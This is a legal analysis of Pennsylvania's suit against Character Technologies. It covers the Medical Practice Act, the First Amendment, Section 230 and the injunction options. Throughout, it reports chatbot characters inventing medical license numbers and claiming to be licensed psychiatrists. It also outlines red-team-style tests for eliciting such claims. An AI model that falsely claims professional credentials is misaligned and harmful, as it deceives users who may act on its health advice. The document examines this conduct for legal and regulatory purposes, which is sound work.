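In August 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, considered a question close to Kagan's. A cancer specialist in Massachusetts and a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by video without New Jersey licenses. In *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, Hardiman (2026) wrote for the court that their advice was speech and that New Jersey restricted it because of its content. He rejected the state's argument that its law mainly concerned conduct.

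Content-based restrictions on speech normally have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, but Hardiman concluded that medical licensing is exempt from it because of its long history. In 1518 Henry VIII authorized a college of physicians to license doctors in London and prosecute unlicensed ones. English physicians of the time observed and prescribed but left manual work to others, so the rule largely restricted what people could say. Nearly every American state required a license by the 1830s. Most then repealed their laws, but by 1898 every state had one again.

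Hardiman held that New Jersey's law would survive even intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The burden was slight because the doctors already had licenses elsewhere, and a New Jersey license would require a few hundred dollars and some paperwork.

This reasoning helps the Board, since Pennsylvania's Act belongs to the same tradition. The Commonwealth Court does not have to follow the Third Circuit, because only the U.S. Supreme Court binds Pennsylvania's courts on questions of federal law. But state judges often find the Third Circuit's decisions persuasive. They could also adopt the approach of the federal appeals court in New York, which is more favorable to the Board. In 2023 that court upheld a licensing law for mental health counselors as content-neutral because the law depended on the purpose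 of a conversation rather than its subject.

*MacDonald*'s reasoning about the burden of licensing applies poorly to Character Technologies. The two doctors could get a license by filling in forms, but no company can get one. For Character Technologies, the licensing requirement is a complete ban, so it matters how much speech the ban covers.

If the ban covers only advice to a particular patient about his own treatment, it is close to what licensing laws have long covered. Hardiman cited a case in which a court found that a New Jersey food-store owner had practiced medicine by diagnosing people's ailments. He also stressed that people without a license can still join public debates about medicine. But if the ban covers any mention of depression to someone who feels sad, it would restrict much ordinary conversation. The two sides in *MacDonald* agreed that the doctors' advice was medical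 practice, so Hardiman left open how much other speech the licensing tradition covers.

Character Technologies could add that states have no long tradition of licensing chatbots. In *Chiles*, the justices rejected Colorado's description of its tradition as too broad, and noted that no state appeared to have had even a bill to license counselors until 1976. The Board would answer that medical licensing has always barred anyone without a license from practicing, whatever tools they use.

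### Are false claims of a license protected?

The First Amendment protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. The Court rejected the government's argument, based on traditional laws against fraud and defamation, that it could restrict false statements in general. No opinion had a majority. Four justices applied a very demanding test, and two others reached the same result with a more flexible one.

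*Alvarez* helps Character Technologies because the medal law resembled part of the Act. Both forbid falsely claiming a distinction, and neither requires proof that anyone believed the claim or was harmed by it.

The justices distinguished the medal law from laws against fraud and against impersonating government officials, and a false claim to hold a medical license has more in common with the lies those laws prohibit. Someone who believes the claim may let the speaker decide whether he needs medication, which is a more serious harm than thinking too highly of someone who lied about a medal. The claim also misrepresents an official act, because only the state can make a person "licensed in PA".

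Still, the Board's case does not fit either exception exactly. Fraud usually requires a knowing lie that someone relies on, and the Board alleges neither the knowledge nor the reliance. A psychiatrist is not a government official. Proof that Character Technologies knew its characters invented license numbers would bring the case closer to fraud, so the Board has another reason to add that allegation.

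The Board might instead argue that the claim was misleading advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. A clinic that listed a false license on its website would have no serious free speech defense. Emilie's question about booking an assessment sounds like one a clinic would ask to attract a patient, and the company sells a monthly subscription. But the investigator used a free account, and the petition does not allege that anyone asked him to pay for the assessment. A court might see the exchange as part of an entertainment product rather than an advertisement for medical care.

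If no exception applied, a court would have to weigh the state's interest against the burden on speech. In *Alvarez*, the four justices suggested that a public database of medal recipients could expose liars without a criminal law. Pennsylvania already has a public registry of licenses, so the company could argue that anyone could have looked up PS306189. This argument is weaker in medicine because a patient who doesn't check may act on bad advice. Even a patient who checks can be misled if a chatbot happens to give a real doctor's number.

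Forbidding the false claim would restrict little speech. Emilie could still play a doctor in a story, discuss depression and explain how antidepressants work, but she could not tell someone asking about his own care that she really had a Pennsylvania license.

A rule about professional titles is harder to defend when it bars accurate descriptions, because a state has much less reason to suppress those than a false license number. In Louisiana, two licensed counselors are challenging a law that bars them from using the words "psychology" or "psychological" to describe their work. CIR, the public interest law firm representing them, says the words are accurate. The phrase "Doctor of psychiatry" in Emilie's profile is harder to classify because, as a description of a fictional character, it is neither true nor false about anyone real.

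### Does it matter that Emilie is fictional?

Pennsylvania could not punish a novelist for writing that Dr. Emilie has license number PS306189, because readers know the sentence is part of a story. The Act has no exception for fiction, but Pennsylvania courts presume that the legislature did not intend to violate the Constitution. If "hold forth" has two plausible meanings, this presumption is a reason to choose the one that does not cover fiction.

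On the license claim, the First Amendment and the Act therefore raise nearly the same question, which is whether ordinary users would understand Emilie's answer as part of a story or as a real claim. If they would understand it as part of a story, the company has not held itself forth as a doctor and does not need the First Amendment. If they would understand it as a real claim, it is a false statement of fact, even if the company calls the speaker a character. The disclaimers are evidence of how users would understand the answer, so a court that found a real claim despite them would already have rejected most of the fiction defense.

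The company would still have an argument based on its users' rights, like the one Conway allowed. Some adults want to act out a scene with a licensed psychiatrist, and a character that stops to deny having a license spoils the scene. The model might also be unable to tell a sincere question from a line of dialogue, so it would have to give the denial every time. This would burden some users, but only slightly. A rule against discussing symptoms would burden them far more, because it would take away information that many people want and that may be correct.

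The Board's case is most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it alleges only that the company's system falsely claimed a Pennsylvania license when a user asked about his own care. The state can check whether that claim is true, and forbidding false claims of licensure does not restrict anyone's opinions about medicine. A case about actual treatment, such as a schedule for reducing a user's antidepressant, could also survive under the reasoning in *MacDonald*, but the Board has not alleged any treatment. A case based on Emilie having "mentioned depression" probably would not survive, and an order broad enough to forbid such remarks would face the same First Amendment objection.

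### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied, as the magazine Reason quotes the law. Someone defamed in a Facebook post, for example, can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Meta, which owns Facebook. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, quotes the law's definition of an information content provider, which covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

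Section 230 protects a defendant that provides or uses an interactive online service when the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Character.AI is an interactive service, and the Board's best theory treats the company as the speaker of Emilie's words, so the dispute would be about who provided them. Because the statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in part" for creating the information, a text can have several providers, and a company that helped create it cannot escape liability on the ground that someone else contributed.

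Being a state agency does not exempt the Board from Section 230. The statute overrides inconsistent state laws, and its exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes.

The best-known test for "development" comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The website matched people looking for housemates. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Fair housing groups alleged illegal discrimination. The court held that the site had helped develop the answers it required, but was not responsible for what users typed in a blank box for additional comments.

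Under this test, a website helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", a phrase Tushnet quotes. Correcting the spelling of a defamatory post is not a material contribution. But if a user writes that a man did not steal a painting and the website deletes the word "not", the website has created the defamation and has no protection.

### The profile

Emilie's profile resembles the box for additional comments. A user probably typed "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." into an empty field, and Character.AI displayed it. Section 230 probably protects the company from liability for those words, even if they violate the Act. It would not have that protection if one of its employees had written them.

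The Board could try to counter this with *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit read Section 230 more narrowly. A ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania died after trying a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The court reasoned that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation because it was TikTok's own expression, even though another user had made the video. The Board could argue that Character.AI similarly promoted Emilie by showing her to people interested in psychiatry.

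This argument has a factual problem. The investigator found Emilie by typing "psychiatry" into a search box, and the petition does not allege that Character.AI recommended Emilie to anyone. The *Anderson* court suggested in a footnote that TikTok might have been more like a repository if the girl had searched for the video.

Like *MacDonald*, *Anderson* does not bind the Commonwealth Court. State courts can interpret the text of Section 230 for themselves, as Massachusetts's highest court did in 2026 when it let the state sue Meta over Instagram's design and the company's own statements about safety. Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, criticizes the court for starting afresh after more than a thousand earlier decisions. Pennsylvania's judges could do the same, or they could use that freedom to give platforms more protection than the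 Third Circuit does.

### The license number

According to the petition, the company's model produced the license number PS306189 and the message "I actually am licensed in PA". No user appears to have typed the number. Under the *Roommates.com* test, this is more than a material contribution, because the false license is itself what the Board calls illegal.

*Bouck v. Meta*, decided by a federal trial court in California in March 2026, is a closely comparable ruling on generated text. Scammers had advertised on Facebook to drive up the price of Chinese penny stocks before selling their own shares. Investors who lost money alleged that Meta's AI tools wrote some of the false statements in the ads. Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from those allegations (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). He accepted that the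 tools needed "inspiration from the scammers" but wrote that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta".

On the same day, Seeborg ruled for Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread ads in which scammers used their likenesses to fake investment endorsements. Seeborg concluded that the scammers alone had made the false statements and that Meta had only provided neutral tools for distributing them. Applied to Character.AI, the two rulings would protect the company when it displays a user's profile but not when its model adds a false claim to be licensed.

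The company would argue that its model is also a neutral tool that only turns one user's character description and another user's questions into dialogue. But neither the description "Doctor of psychiatry" nor the investigator's question mentioned a London medical degree, a stint in Philadelphia or a license number. White's test also suggests that the model supplied these details, since other companies' chatbots invented license numbers too.

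This argument against the company depends on what Emilie's creator wrote. If the creator had put the license number in a hidden part of the description and the model merely repeated it, the company would have a much better claim to protection. Goldman reads *Bouck* as drawing roughly this distinction, between new material and material that a model copies word for word from a user or its index. The Board should therefore obtain the full description before relying on the number.

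The company might also argue that a model only rearranges its training text, which other people wrote. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* expects AI companies to make this "remix" argument, and says it should fail if the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. Even if PS306189 appeared somewhere in the training text, presumably nobody had written that it was Emilie's license to practice medicine in Pennsylvania, so the chatbot's statement that it was would be new.

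*Bouck* is a limited precedent. Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it. Goldman sees this as a familiar pattern, where the argument that defeats Section 230 later defeats the lawsuit. Once the investors had argued that Meta helped write the false ads, their case became a claim about false statements in the sale of securities, which they could not bring under state law. The Board does not have this problem, because proving that the company wrote the license claim would both weaken the Section 230 defense and strengthen the Board's case that the company held itself forth as a doctor.

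Other recent developments point the same way, though they settle little. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, but it is unclear whether Google had invoked Section 230. That month, Jonathan Blavin and a colleague wrote that courts seem more reluctant to apply Section 230 in generative AI cases, at least when deciding whether to dismiss them early, according to a summary of their article in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Blavin defended the chatbot company Character Technologies in *Garcia*, so he has little reason to exaggerate this reluctance.

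### Using both defenses together

Character Technologies would have some trouble combining the two defenses, because Section 230 requires it to say that somebody else provided Emilie's words, while claiming a speaker's right under the First Amendment requires it to say that the words are its own expression. The law lets a defendant make inconsistent arguments in the alternative, and the company could avoid most of the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive the messages. But a judge would notice if the company described Emilie's claim to be licensed as both its own protected speech and someone else's.

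The petition's wording matters more for Section 230 than for the First Amendment. Section 230 could defeat the Pennsylvania Department of State's "by allowing" theory, which treats the company as a host. The "through the use of" theory would probably survive if the Board relies on messages the model generated.

The model also used a title in those messages when it wrote that an assessment was "within my remit as a Doctor". The Board can therefore rely on the messages to argue that the company used a doctor's title, without seeking to hold the company liable for the profile. It could still offer the profile as evidence of how a user would have understood the messages, because Section 230 limits a company's liability but doesn't restrict the evidence a court may consider.

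## What order did the Board request, and what would it require?

The Board asked the court only to order Character Technologies to stop practicing medicine unlawfully. If the Board wins, the Act appears to require the court to issue an injunction, but neither the Act nor the petition specifies what the company would have to change. An order that stops characters from claiming a Pennsylvania medical license would be the easiest to obey and enforce. A general order to stop practicing medicine would leave the company unsure how to comply, and a ban on every doctor character would prohibit more than the Act does.

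### The request and the announcement

The Pennsylvania Department of State makes its request in one sentence at the end of the petition, asking for an order that the company "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". The Board does not ask for money, name Emilie or any other character, or propose a change to the software. It also omits the usual closing request for any other relief the court thinks proper, which would have more clearly invited the judges to write their own detailed terms.

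Governor Shapiro's administration announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction and an order to stop companion bots from "posing as licensed professionals and providing medical advice". However, the petition does not request a temporary order, and its final request covers only medicine.

Some coverage merged the two. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* reported that the suit itself asks for a preliminary injunction. A legal blog post, Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist*, said the Board wants to stop the company from providing chatbots that "include characters that purport to be health care professionals". Those words appear in the petition, but in a background paragraph about the site. An order in those terms would also cover characters that claim to be nurses, dentists or pharmacists, whom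 other state boards license.

A party that wants a temporary order from the Commonwealth Court normally files a separate application for special relief under Rule 1532 of the Pennsylvania Rules of Appellate Procedure. No known news report or legal commentary describes such an application in this case. The Department's lawyers may have filed one without publicity, or the governor may have announced an application that they never filed.

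### What section 422.38 tells the court to do

Section 422.38 of the Pennsylvania Statutes does not require the Board to show "that any person is individually injured", so its petition can rely on an investigator who knew he was talking to software.

If the court determines that a respondent "has engaged" in unlawful practice, it "shall enjoin him from so practicing". In many injunction suits, a judge who finds a violation can still decide that no order is needed, but the word "shall" appears to remove that choice here. Because "has engaged" refers to the past, the company probably could not end the case just by deleting Emilie. Fixing the model behind all its characters would give it a better argument that the case was over.

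The word "so" in "so practicing" helps the company, because the natural reading is that the court must forbid the kind of practice it has found. If the Board proves only that the chatbot falsely claimed a license, and the court accepts that such a claim falls under section 422.38 at all, "so practicing" would mean making false claims like that one. The section would then not require the court to forbid conversations about depression.

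The same section provides that procedure "shall be the same as in any other injunction suit". The company would keep its right to a hearing, to present evidence and to appeal.

The injunction would last "unless and until" the respondent obtains a license. A person, such as a doctor trained abroad who started seeing patients too early, could meet that condition by passing the examinations and getting a license. No company can get one, so for Character Technologies the order would have no end date. But the order would forbid only unlawful practice, so the company could keep its site open as long as nothing on it amounted to practicing medicine. It could also ask the court to lift the order if the legislature ever created a license for AI systems.

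### The penalties the Board did not seek

An injunction under the Act is in addition to any other punishment. Section 422.39 of the Pennsylvania Statutes sets the criminal penalties, which increase after the first conviction. Each later conviction carries a fine of $5,000 to $20,000, a prison term of six months to a year, or both. A corporation's responsible staff can also face these penalties.

The Board can impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 on an unlicensed person who practices medicine. A majority of its members must vote for the penalty, and the Board must first offer the accused a hearing. The Board fined Diane Goslin, the midwife, $10,000, which exceeds this limit, so it was presumably relying on a separate penalty law.

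The Board's suit seeks none of these penalties. A conviction would require a prosecutor and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a civil penalty would require a separate proceeding before the Board. The amounts are also small for a company whose platform attracted a bid of over $32 million. An injunction gives the state more leverage because, if the company disobeys, a court can hold it in contempt and impose fines that grow until it complies.

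The choice also turned out to be useful in the bankruptcy, because the exemption for government enforcement suits lets an agency enforce an order to stop unlawful conduct but not collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process.

### Could the Board get a temporary order?

If the state does apply for a preliminary injunction, it will have to meet a test that Nigro (2003), in *Summit Towne Centre, Inc. v. The Shoe Show of Rocky Mount, Inc*, set out for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. The applicant must show that:

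- the order is necessary to prevent immediate and irreparable harm that money could not make good
- refusing the order would do more harm than granting it, and granting it would not substantially harm others with an interest in the case
- the order would return the parties to where they stood just before the alleged wrong
- the applicant's right to relief is clear, and it is likely to win
- the order is reasonably suited to stopping the conduct
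- the order would not harm the public interest

A party that fails any one of these loses. In *Summit Towne*, a shoe store in an Erie County shopping center closed before its lease ended. The landlord asked a court to make it reopen, arguing that one empty shop would start a "domino effect". The landlord's only witness spoke mostly about hypothetical shopping centers and gave no figures on lost sales or vacancies. The trial judge refused the order, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

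The Board would also have trouble producing such figures. It has not identified any patient who delayed treatment because of Emilie. But an older decision gives government agencies an easier way to show irreparable harm. In *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission v. Israel*, the commission sued to stop people from running taxis in Philadelphia without the certificates the law required. The Supreme Court adopted the opinion of the trial judge, Woodside, who reasoned that when the legislature declares conduct unlawful, that is "tantamount in law to calling it injurious to the public", and that continuing the conduct is irreparable injury. Courts still use the decision regularly. Syfert's *Pennsylvania Pub. Util. Comm'n v. Israel* (1947), a database entry that reprints the opinion and lists later citations, includes a 2014 case in which the Supreme Court described the rule again.

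*Israel* fits the Board's case well because both involve a state agency trying to stop someone from offering a service to the public without the required permission. But the rule applies only once there is good reason to think the conduct is unlawful, and Woodside had found that the commission made an initial showing of unlawfulness at the hearing. Taxi companies plainly needed certificates to carry passengers for pay, while the main dispute in the Board's case is whether a company needs a medical license for what Emilie wrote. Under *Israel*, the Board therefore doesn't have to prove harm separately, but the result depends even more on whether it is likely to win.

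The hardest requirement for the Board to meet is showing that its right is "clear". The Board has strong evidence that the chatbot claimed a license, but no known Pennsylvania decision treats a company as practicing medicine through its chatbot's words. A judge might think the Board will probably win and still hesitate to call its right clear.

Delay is another problem because the harm must be immediate as well as irreparable. The state announced in May that it was seeking a temporary order. If it has not applied for one by December, the company will ask why the matter has become urgent. The petition also gives no date for the conversation with Emilie, so the Board would need recent evidence. An investigator could ask Emilie and a few similar characters about their licenses again shortly before the hearing.

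The Board would not necessarily need statistics to show harm. *CKHS, Inc. v. Prospect Medical Holdings, Inc* (Mundy, 2025) concerned a Delaware County hospital whose owner planned to end emergency care there. A public health official with 22 years of experience testified that losing a familiar hospital almost always harms a community's health, although she had collected no data on this one. The trial judge found her testimony sufficient and stopped the change. The Commonwealth Court reversed because it wanted "concrete evidence", but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that the trial judge had reasonable grounds. In the Character Technologies case, the Commonwealth Court is the trial court, so it could accept an expert's account of how false credentials affect patients. The Supreme Court would be reluctant to overturn its decision either way.

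Whether the remaining requirements are met depends on how much the Board asks for. An order against false license claims would cost the company little and would restore the situation that existed before the chatbot made the claim. The company could hardly argue that the public benefits from invented license numbers. Woodside rejected this kind of argument, writing that the idea of a violation of law benefiting the public was "without merit". An order removing every doctor character would be much harder to justify. It would affect users who enjoy medical dramas and have never asked a character about their own health, and it could lower the value of the platform while the company's creditors await the proceeds of its sale.

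### What makes an order enforceable?

The next three orders are illustrations, and neither side is known to have proposed any of them. They differ mainly in how clearly they would specify what the company must do.

The order needs to be clear because courts generally hold a party in contempt only if the order was definite enough for the party to know what it required. In Pennsylvania, the party seeking contempt normally also has to show that the other party acted with wrongful intent. This standard is awkward to apply to a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time. The company might obey an order in good faith and still be unable to promise that no character will ever break it.

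### Illustration 1: an order that repeats the Act

*Character Technologies shall not practice medicine and surgery, or attempt to offer to practice it, without a license.*

This is closest to what the Board requested and to the wording of section 422.38, but it gives engineers the least guidance. The company believes that its characters are fiction and that it has never practiced medicine, so it could change nothing and claim to comply. A more cautious company might delete every doctor character, block the word "depression" and send anyone who mentions a symptom to a hotline, and it could also claim to comply.

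The Board would have no agreed way to check compliance. Its investigators could collect worrying conversations, but the two sides would have to argue again over whether each one was medical practice. The site has more than 18 million characters, so these disputes could continue indefinitely.

Contempt would be difficult to prove for the same reason. General wording works better when everyone knows what the forbidden activity is. When the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania told Gimbel Brothers not to practice optometry "directly or indirectly", the store knew it had to stop examining customers' eyes, and the court also forbade it to employ optometrists for that purpose. The forbidden activity is less clear in Emilie's case. A written opinion explaining exactly which messages broke the Act would help the company interpret the order, but it would be simpler to put that explanation in the order itself.

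### Illustration 2: an order against claiming a Pennsylvania license

*Character Technologies shall not send a user in Pennsylvania any message in which a character claims to hold a Pennsylvania license to practice medicine.*

The company could first train or instruct the model to answer questions about licenses truthfully, whatever role a character is playing. It could then add a filter, a second program that reads each reply before the user sees it and blocks any claim to be licensed. The filter would have to read the user's question as well, because a reply like "Of course I am" is a claim to be licensed only if the user has asked something like "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" The company would also have to scan the profiles that users write, though Section 230 may protect it from liability for those.

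The company wouldn't need to know where users live, because a character's claim to hold a Pennsylvania license is false wherever the user is. It could apply the same rule everywhere and avoid errors from guessing users' locations.

Some evidence suggests this is achievable. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed when Spotlight PA's reporter tested them. A Replika character did. Replika later said it had "taken measures" to address "valid concerns" raised by the Pennsylvania suit, but did not explain what they were, according to Insurance Journal's *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (2026), a reprint of the reporter's article. Cooley's *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (2026) advises companies to enforce limits with content moderation and constraints on the model, and not with disclaimers alone.

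A state office could not feasibly check 18 million characters one at a time. At one minute each, a single investigator would need about 34 years without a break. But the characters share the company's underlying technology, so the Board could test a sample. Its investigators could pick characters that present themselves as doctors, then describe a symptom to each and ask about a license in several ways.

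If a test of *n* randomly chosen conversations produces no false claims, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. After 3,000 clean conversations, the rate would probably be below one in 1,000. If users asked the question 100,000 times a month, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100 false claims a month.

The sample should come from the doctor characters that people use most, which would require the company's help. A random sample of the 18 million characters would consist largely of pirates, anime heroes and others with no medical role, and many would have few users. Some of the conversations should be long, because the consumer groups that tested Character.AI's therapists found that the chatbots became less cautious over time. In others, the tester should tell an ordinary character that it is a doctor, as the reporter did to get a license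 number from Replika.

The company could also search its own records for false claims. According to Route Fifty, a company spokesperson told City & State that the company already uses "red-teaming", or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, so it presumably has people who know how to run such tests. Giving the state access to the records could expose users' private conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the company as holding private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. Test accounts would let the Board check the system without reading users' conversations.

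This order is the best suited to enforcement through contempt because a court can easily tell whether a message claims a Pennsylvania license. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a character who says only that she is "on staff at a hospital in Pittsburgh". Deciding how to treat a single mistake is harder. A flat ban is clear, but the company may be unable to comply perfectly. An order to take "reasonable steps" would be fairer but vaguer. A court could combine the two by keeping the flat ban, setting a testing schedule, and giving the company a fixed number of days to correct any failure the Board reports. If the company then ignored a report, that would be good evidence of wrongful intent.

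Under the order, Emilie could still be called a "Doctor of psychiatry", claim to be registered in London and offer an assessment. If the court also finds the title or the offer unlawful, it could extend the order to cover them, for instance by forbidding a character to offer a user a diagnosis while presenting itself as a licensed physician. Each addition would need its own test.

### Illustration 3: an order against clinician characters

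*Character Technologies shall not make any character that presents itself as a health care professional available to users in Pennsylvania.*

This comes closest to the governor's announcement. The company would first have to decide which characters count as clinicians. A psychiatrist who offers an assessment clearly does, but the site may also have battlefield medics, medieval healers, veterinarians and doctors who assist detectives. The company would then need software to identify the clinicians from characters' names and descriptions. Even if the software were right 99% of the time, it would misclassify about 180,000 of 18 million characters.

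The company would have to monitor conversations as well as character profiles, because a character can start playing a doctor mid-conversation if the user asks it to.

The company would also have to work out which users are in Pennsylvania. Websites usually estimate location from a device's internet address, but the estimate can be wrong near a state border, and users can disguise their address with a virtual private network (a service that routes traffic through another location). Asking for exact locations would be more accurate but would require collecting more personal data from people who discuss their mental health on the site. The company could avoid the problem by removing the characters for everyone, but then a Pennsylvania court's order would change the service for users in every other state.

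An investigator in Harrisburg could easily search for "psychiatry" again and see whether the many characters had gone. But an empty results page might mean only that the company had blocked the search term. The Board would also have to try other words and direct links, and test whether ordinary characters would take on the role of a psychiatrist.

The parties at a contempt hearing could argue over whether an army medic is a "health care professional", even though the order looks specific. A list of forbidden titles would reduce this uncertainty, but users are good at getting around such lists with new spellings.

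A more basic objection is that the Medical Practice Act doesn't support an order this broad. The order would cover professions that other boards license and characters who play a doctor only in a story, and it would face serious First Amendment objections. *Summit Towne* requires a temporary order to be suited to stopping the conduct in the petition. This one would be poorly suited to that, since the company could stop the false license claims without removing any characters.

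### Combining general and specific terms

The court in the Emilie case could model its order on the decree that the Supreme Court affirmed in *Israel*, the taxi case. That decree barred the defendants generally from providing an unauthorized public service and specifically from operating vehicles with the word "taxicab" or "cab" on them, which anyone could check from the street. The court could likewise forbid unlawful practice in the words of the Act, which would satisfy section 422.38, and add a specific ban on claiming a Pennsylvania license, which would have most of the practical effect.

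According to Syfert's copy of the opinion, the decree also barred the taxi owners from "permitting or suffering" others to use their vehicles in the forbidden way. This could support the Board's complaint that Character Technologies "allowed" Emilie to pose as a doctor. The Act does not forbid allowing someone else's unlicensed practice, but a court that has found that the company itself broke the law may be able to order the company to control the system it used to do so.

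The wording also affects the Board's chances of getting a temporary order. Nigro notes that appeals courts review preliminary injunctions differently when they are mandatory, meaning they command someone to act. Pennsylvania courts are generally more reluctant to grant mandatory ones. The Board would do better to ask the court to forbid false license claims than to make the company install a particular filter. The company could then choose its own method, and the court wouldn't have to decide how the software should work.

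### Who would have to obey the order?

An injunction normally binds the parties to a suit and people who act for them or help them disobey it. It does not automatically bind a company that later buys a party's assets. An order against Character Technologies alone would therefore achieve little once the sale of Character.AI closes.

The coalition of states in the bankruptcy case has raised a similar concern about Character Technologies' limits on minors' use of its chatbots. The Illinois Attorney General's Office points out that these limits are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. A buyer could also reverse any voluntary change to how the characters answer questions about their licenses.

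The Board could ask the Commonwealth Court to add the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as a respondent, or Pennsylvania could ask the bankruptcy court to make the sale conditional on the buyer accepting similar terms. If the Board adds the buyer, it should also test the platform again under its new owner. The conversation in the petition took place that spring, before the sale, so the buyer could fairly argue that it is not responsible for an investigator's exchange with another company's system.

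## What does a licensing law leave out, and what have other states enacted?

The Medical Practice Act works best against a chatbot that claims to be a doctor. It may not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice without claiming a credential, or a product that acts as a therapist but avoids the title. Some states have passed AI-specific laws against the kind of false claim at issue in the Board's suit, and others forbid companies to offer AI therapy. Pennsylvania does not appear to have passed either kind of law.

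### The case for using the existing law

The Act's main advantage is that it was already in force when the investigator found Emilie. A new law can take years to pass, and courts then have to work out what it means. Under the Act, the Board doesn't have to show that a patient was injured. It also doesn't have to prove that anything in the chat was medically wrong, which would probably have required expert witnesses.

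A general law is also harder to design around. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares recent state laws on companion chatbots. These laws commonly ban misrepresenting licensed professional services, but they differ significantly in which products they cover. A company sued under one of them can argue that its product is not a companion chatbot. It cannot make that argument under the Medical Practice Act because the Act does not define a chatbot.

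### The case against relying on it

Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen make the most developed criticism in an essay published by the Petrie-Flom Center and the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. They think that if a ban on unlicensed practice can cover any chatbot, it should cover one like Emilie, but they object that few future cases will look like this one.

Amir and his co-authors start from the fact that laws like Pennsylvania's forbid both practicing medicine without a license and falsely presenting oneself as a practitioner. The Board's suit is about false presentation, and companies can avoid that kind of suit fairly easily. Amir and his co-authors regard a chatbot's claim to be licensed as a likely design mistake, which companies have strong reasons to fix now that a medical board has sued over one. They would count such fixes as a success, but regulators would then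 have few false claims to pursue.

Regulators would then have to show that a chatbot had practiced medicine, and a court would have to decide when a conversation becomes medical care. That decision is especially hard in mental health, where conversation is often the treatment. A therapist asks about symptoms, interprets the answers and helps the patient see a situation differently. A chatbot can move from sympathetic replies to assessment and then therapy without a clear break.

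With a human practitioner, a court can also consider circumstances such as an appointment, a fee or a clinic. These clues are mostly missing with a chatbot. It is always available, a subscription usually costs the same whatever the user discusses, and people use the same chat window for homework and for a crisis. The essay concludes that a ruling on Emilie would reveal little about the many more conversations in which a chatbot claims no license but provides something like care, and suggests that those conversations may need a law designed for conversational AI.

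The essay cites a 2026 American Psychological Association survey in which 39% of psychologists said that patients had used AI to diagnose themselves.

Deciding when talk becomes treatment is a real problem, but the essay's prediction that chatbots will soon stop claiming false licenses looks premature. A month after the Board sued, White got false license numbers from characters on five other services. General-purpose assistants gave him none, so the essay may be right about them. But on a role-playing site, a false license is less clearly a mistake, because a character cast as a doctor is supposed to answer like one.

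The ban on false presentation also covers more than claims to hold a license. A chatbot that promised to diagnose and treat a user might be purporting to practice medicine, even if it never mentioned a credential.

### Harmful advice and unlabeled therapy

The Act may not cover medical advice like ChatGPT's in the Florida pastor's suit. Law360 does not report that the chatbot claimed to be a doctor, so in Pennsylvania the Board would have had to argue that ChatGPT's replies were themselves diagnosis or treatment.

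That argument would prohibit too much, because the Act's ban does not depend on accuracy. The Board would have to treat every reply of that kind as unlawful, including both the dangerous ones and those that sent people to the hospital in time.

In a similar case, a private plaintiff in California alleges that ChatGPT broke state law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. His case could test whether advice alone can count as unlicensed practice, though a ruling under California law would not bind a Pennsylvania court.

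Suppose a company sells a "wellness companion" app called Sol. Each evening Sol asks a user about her mood, points out that she keeps expecting the worst, and gives her an exercise, which it adjusts the next day. Sol never uses the words "therapy", "diagnosis" or "license". A human who did this for a living might well need a license, but possibly not a medical one, because other Pennsylvania boards license psychologists and counselors. The Board of Medicine would have to show that Sol was treating an ailment "of the human body", and the company would reply that Sol was teaching a healthy habit.

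Cooley suggests a practical distinction between a chatbot that offers generic tips on managing stress and one that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends a course of treatment. The essay's point is that Sol does a little of both.

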